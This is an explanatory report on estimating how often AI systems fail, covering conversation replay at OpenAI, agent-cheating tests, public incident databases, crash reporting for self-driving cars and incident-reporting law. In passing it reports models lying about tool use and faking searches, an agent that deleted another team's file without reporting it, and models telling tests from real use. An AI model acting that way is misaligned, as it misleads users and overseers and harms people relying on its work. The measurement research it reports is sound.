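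The results include a rare comparison between random conversations and ones selected for failure. OpenAI also tests new models on "Challenging Prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Replaying random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which those prompts never produced from any of the models. When the researchers included smaller changes, for a total of 27 cases, random conversations gave 20 correct predictions and the Challenging Prompts gave 16.

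Predicting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| | Previous model in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The prediction was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, every prediction would have been within a factor of about 2.5.

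For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replay gave a closer estimate than assuming no change from the previous model, but its average score was no better. It did better when a rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, giving the closer estimate in 8 of 11 cases, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about before a release.

The same judge produced both the predicted and the measured rates, so a match between them doesn't show that either is the true failure rate. The researchers validated the judge but acknowledge that it may be imperfect. It would have to be extremely accurate to measure rates this low. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would add 10 cases per 100,000 replies, more than twice the 4.6 measured for extremist content.

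OpenAI also searched about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of any one new kind would be at most about 0.0004%. The researchers claim a looser limit of 0.003%, because they assumed that their search would reliably find a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. Even a replay of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

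AI agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and an untested model could do real damage with access to live systems. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI gave another model the original conversation and a copy of the code, and had it imitate the tools' responses. A third model, asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

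### Conversations missing from the sample

The ChatGPT study covers only part of ChatGPT's use. OpenAI left out users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models, along with Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and developers using its API. It also left out conversations with attached files for technical reasons, so a wrong explanation of an uploaded lease would not appear in the results.

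Sampling more of the conversations that reviewers can examine doesn't show how often the others fail. Suppose reviewers find a failure rate of 1% in the 70% of conversations they can examine. If the other 30% have the same rate, the overall rate is also 1%, but if their rate is 5%, the overall rate is 2.2%. There is no good reason to assume that the two rates are equal, because people who opt out may discuss more sensitive subjects, and businesses may give the model longer and harder tasks.

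A developer that doesn't keep a business customer's conversations can't audit them later. It could ask the customer to check a random sample and share only the number of failures. If the contract allows it, the developer could instead run an automated judge during each conversation and store only the result, but it couldn't later check whether the judge was right. Until it has one of these kinds of data, the developer can at least publish the share of use that its estimate covers.

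Researchers outside the company have even less access. Williams and colleagues tested whether public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 could replace OpenAI's private data. Predictions from WildChat were accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations.

### Tests with known exposure

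Controlled tests avoid the privacy problem because they don't need real users. The tester knows how many times the system ran and can check every run. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

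The scores ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference far too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain because Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be much better than Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%.

The scores don't show how often the agents cheat in real use, because nobody knows how often real tasks offer similar opportunities. If one task in 50 offers one, and Claude Opus 5.5 behaves as it did in the test, it would cheat in about 0.08% of all tasks. If one in five does, the figure would be 0.8%. The ranking could also change if real work consisted mostly of the scenarios in which a generally honest model does badly.

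Developers often make their tests difficult on purpose. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental-health tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Like a collection of user flags, such a test can show whether a new model handles known problems better, but it exaggerates how common those problems are.

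Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The researchers did not examine Gray Swan's scenarios, which may be more or less realistic than the tests they studied.

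## What do public AI incident reports say about how often AI systems fail?

People outside AI companies can't audit private conversations, so they often rely on public databases compiled mostly from news reports. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Both are good evidence that particular kinds of harm happen but poor evidence of how often, because some harms are thousands of times as likely as others to reach a database, and neither database records how much people use the systems.

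### From an event to a database entry

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six steps that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. The reporting probability is the chance of passing all six, which is the product of the chances at each step. These invented figures compare a fatal robotaxi crash with an unfair credit decision:

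| Step | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair credit decision |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 100% | 20% |
| Someone recognises that AI played a part | 95% | 10% |
| A record survives | 100% | 50% |
| The press or another public source reports it | 95% | 2% |
| The database picks up the report | 90% | 50% |
| The event fits the database's definition | 100% | 80% |
| **Reporting probability** | **81%** | **0.008%** |

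If there were ten such crashes and 100,000 such credit decisions, the database would contain about eight of each. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not have got past the first step if Anthropic had not found it.

The AI Incident Database depends on people to send in articles, and most submit what they happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. If a few of the busiest lost interest, the database could add fewer new incidents. The OECD's monitor instead takes groups of related articles from a news service and uses language models to decide which describe AI incidents. It depends less on volunteers but still can't include a harm that no journalist covered.

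### What counts as one incident?

The databases also use different counting rules. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, although the two probably draw on many of the same sources. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and "near harm". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor classifies events that were only potentially harmful as "hazards", and it had another 5,312 of these.

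One reason for the OECD's higher total is that its software groups articles only within a four-day window. If a newspaper returns to a story a month later, the monitor may record a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

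A single entry can also cover many people. The same search of the AI Incident Database found 12 matches for 2025. An AI model estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

Editors of incident databases have to decide how to count similar failures. Paeth and colleagues point out that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small probability of a false answer can affect thousands of people. The AI Incident Database has proposed recording near-identical cases as "variants" of one incident. This would keep the database readable, but anyone who counted only the main incidents would miss most of the failures.

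### Testing the database against California's crash records

Self-driving cars allow a rare check of a public database against a more complete record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's collision reports with 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, is one of the researchers, so the team had no obvious reason to want it to do badly.

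They borrowed the idea of phases from public health, where officials may need to know whether a disease is spreading before they have reliable case numbers. The six phases were no evidence of incidents, rare, rapidly expanding, persistently high, persistent but under control, and rare because of effective controls. A formula assigned each month a phase based on how its number of incidents compared with the average for the whole period, and on the trend over three months. They applied the formula separately to the database and the state's reports, then checked how often the phases matched.

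They matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, is therefore:

**κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

That is barely better than chance, so the database gave almost no information about the phase in California's records. The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated (0.12). Shifting the database by two months, to allow for slow press coverage, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

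More than half the mismatches were unavoidable, so the test was harsher than the kappa alone indicates. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months reportedly compared. (The stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.) The formula always assigned those 46 months to the "no evidence" phase, but California had collisions every month, so the phases could never match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, which is still poor agreement.

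The two sources also cover different events. The database's incidents come from several places and include incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance system and a case in which the navigation app Waze sent drivers towards wildfires. Even a perfect record of those events might not follow the trend in California's test collisions. Because the database has at most four incidents a month, a single news story could also move a month into another phase.

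Clearer evidence of how press coverage can mislead comes from October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. In California's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, self-driving incidents became slightly more common over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media attention. The increase was small enough to be chance, but the database showed no drop in incidents after a major operator took its cars off the road.

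The researchers argue that people can learn more by reading the database's reports than by applying a formula to them. They used the reports to identify when Waymo began testing in California, when Cruise expanded there and when it stopped. These events help explain changes in the number of cars on the road. But the researchers already had the state's figures, so this doesn't show that experts without those figures would have reached the same conclusions.

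### What happens when the mileage is known?

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AI Incident Database recorded 39 self-driving incidents, and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. Dividing incidents by miles gives 1.67 per million miles, but this isn't a true failure rate because the incidents could have happened anywhere and the mileage covers only California.

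Abraham and colleagues also found that incidents per mile fell over the period while the number of incidents stayed flat. They suggest that growing use rather than growing danger explains the number. That is plausible, but a fall this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27).

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes self-driving cars as the one area of AI where the exposure problem largely does not exist. Santoro credits mandatory reporting, including the rules of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the federal rules don't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

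The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under certain conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but need an attentive driver. For both, companies must report a crash within five days of learning about it if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, triggered an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and file monthly reports on many less serious crashes.

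NHTSA warns that the reports may not be representative of all crashes. Some cars send crash data to their maker automatically, while other makers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same number of miles, but one learns of 95 and the other of 30. The second would appear about three times as safe, even after dividing by mileage.

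Changes to the reporting rules can also produce false trends. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report some crashes with damage under $1,000, such as when another car hits a stationary robotaxi. Reports of minor crashes could therefore fall even if the cars drove no better. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, objected that the new rules dropped some reporting requirements and did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

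A comparison with human drivers has a further problem, because people don't report all their crashes to the police. Abraham and colleagues put the US average at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Suppose a robotaxi company reports every collision and has 3 per million miles. Whether its cars crash more often than people depends on the share of human crashes that the police record:

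| Share of human crashes that police record | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 5.25 | 3.0 |

The robotaxis look worse than human drivers in the first row and much better in the last. Comparing only severe crashes would reduce this uncertainty, since fatal collisions are much less likely to go unreported than minor ones. The comparison should also use similar roads, because crashes are more likely per mile in city traffic than on an empty motorway.

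### Deepfakes, hiring tools and chatbots

For most other AI systems, nobody outside the company knows the exposure, and sometimes nobody knows it at all. Santoro points out that no register records how many deepfakes people make, and experts don't agree on what to count. The exposure could be the number of fake videos, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake video could do harm.

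Abraham and colleagues tried to estimate exposure to deepfakes from the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted the stars users had given each tool, halving each star's weight every two years. From February to September 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the data. After adjusting for stars and public interest in deepfakes, the researchers found the risk was close to its historical average.

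That conclusion depends heavily on whether stars track use, and someone who makes a deepfake with a commercial app may never visit GitHub. If incidents doubled while stars tripled, incidents per star would fall by a third. But if people made only 50% more deepfakes over the same period, incidents per deepfake would rise by a third. The researchers got similar long-term results when they changed how quickly stars lost their weight, but this doesn't test whether stars measure use well.

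Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, but employers don't have to disclose when AI helps screen a candidate, so the estimate doesn't show how many decisions these tools influence. If 50 people prove that a tool wrongly rejected them, the rate of proven cases is one in 20,000 if the tool screened a million applicants and one in two million if it screened 100 million. The true failure rate would be higher in either case, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

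Even with good records, the failure rate depends on which unit is counted. In medicine, Santoro suggests counting every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, or every patient visit in which it is active. If a hospital had ten harmful errors in 200,000 outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 visits, its failure rate would be 0.005% per output, 0.2% per decision or 1% per visit.

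Mengesha and colleagues attempted a full estimate for chatbots. They wanted to know how often US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm received a response that encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They combined OpenAI's figures on such conversations with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching incidents in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
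| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The number of incidents in the database rose sixfold, but the estimated failure rate per conversation fell by almost half, and the total number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds. Someone who looked only at the database could wrongly conclude from these incidents that chatbot conversations had become far more dangerous.

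The estimate is much less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and they took the share of harmful responses from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which probably exaggerate how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. When they allowed for rough margins of error, they found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell.

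The incident reports also had almost no influence on the result, because the minimum number of harmful conversations they provided was far too low to affect the estimate. The number of harmful responses is the estimated number of conversations multiplied by OpenAI's failure rates, so the fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's tests and the growth in use during 2025.

### What the law requires developers to report

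New laws will give governments some reports that never reach the press. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In April 2026, Santoro expected the reporting rules to take effect that August.

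California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they apply only to a handful of leading AI developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. An error such as a chatbot misreading a lease would not qualify, no matter how often it happened.

These laws may add little to the public record. The EU's authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports they receive, and neither state law requires public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues wrote that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also lists China and South Korea. The two papers may classify China's rules differently, since those rules require companies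 to report "illegal content" to the government.

None of this gives regulators a ready way to calculate failure rates. The AI Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Santoro concluded that neither the EU's reporting rules nor the OECD's planned common framework had solved the lack of exposure data. In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms such as "failure", "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a path towards federal reporting. Common definitions would make counts easier to compare, but calculating a rate would still require data on use.

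### Does incident reporting need a rate?

Some incident reporting works well without exposure data. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the agency's crash order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects. One report of a car that failed to recognise a pedestrian can justify an investigation, however many vehicles its maker operates. NHTSA rejected most proposals to expand the order because they would increase the burden on companies or require a costly redesign.

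Wei and Heim also warn against expecting one reporting system both to help people learn from mistakes and to hold companies responsible for them. In the nine industries they studied, systems rarely succeeded at both. People who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information about their own errors. If regulators used the same reports to rank companies by failure rate, companies might become more reluctant to submit them.

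The argument for reporting exposure is that people will treat counts as rates anyway. Abraham and colleagues describe how a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that deepfake fraud was happening "on an industrial scale" and described the post as a study. The claim may be true, but a collection of news reports can't establish how common the fraud is. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, and 90% saw a need for measures of how often AI incidents happen and whether they are increasing.

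Both insurers and manufacturers have complained that crash reports for self-driving cars lack mileage data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety urged NHTSA to require standard mileage reports. Auto Innovators, a carmakers' association, said the data were of limited use because they weren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles driven.

California's rules let officials investigate collisions quickly and also measure how often they happen. Companies report each collision soon after it occurs and report their mileage separately once a year. AI developers could similarly publish their total number of conversations or agent tasks. This would take little extra work, since they can already count both on their own servers, and it would not delay reports of serious incidents.

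Even if we know how much a system is used, its reported failure rate could be too low if some failures go unreported. Suppose a chatbot developer reports 20 serious incidents in two billion conversations. That is one in 100 million, which the developer could advertise as its failure rate. But if people noticed and reported only one serious failure in a thousand, the true rate would be one in 100,000.

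Some industries have also estimated the probability that an incident is reported. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's database. Most reports came through one central system, and the rest came through at least ten others. Airlines and regulators can adjust for the missing 9% with some confidence. Nobody has a comparable figure for harmful chatbot conversations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not easily compare.

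### Why companies may prefer not to look

Companies are often best placed to find AI failures. A detailed written account of a failure helps engineers prevent it from happening again, but it can also be used in court by someone suing the company. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that this makes companies reluctant to document harm. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor expects courts to apply the same kind of product liability law to AI.

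McGregor says many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and flags without calling them incidents. These can help engineers almost as much, but the public doesn't see them. He recommends that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their legal risk. That could make products safer without giving outsiders a better idea of how often the products fail.

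If a company has to report only the failures it knows about, a reporting law can strengthen its incentive not to look for them. NHTSA tries to limit this by defining knowledge broadly. A carmaker must act on information from any source, including news articles and customer complaints, even before verifying it. But it doesn't have to investigate further after filing its first report, and a carmaker whose vehicles record little data will have less to report.

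Regulators may also have reasons to avoid reports. Wei and Heim note that a large number of incidents can make a regulator look as though it has failed. They point to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs at the aviation regulator's request. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it can promise anonymity and some legal protection to people who report mistakes. Abraham and colleagues suggest offering legal protection to companies that disclose near misses. More disclosure would help engineers, but it would also increase the number of reported incidents, which the public could mistake for a decline in safety.

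Companies would reduce this problem by publishing how they searched for failures. Suppose two developers each have 1,000 serious failures in ten million conversations. The first reviews a random tenth of its conversations and finds 100 failures, while the second waits for complaints and learns of ten. If both publish only those totals, the first looks ten times worse. If the first also reports that it checked one million conversations at random, readers can work out that about one in 10,000 failed. Readers can't calculate the second developer's failure rate from its ten complaints, even if it also publishes its total number of conversations.
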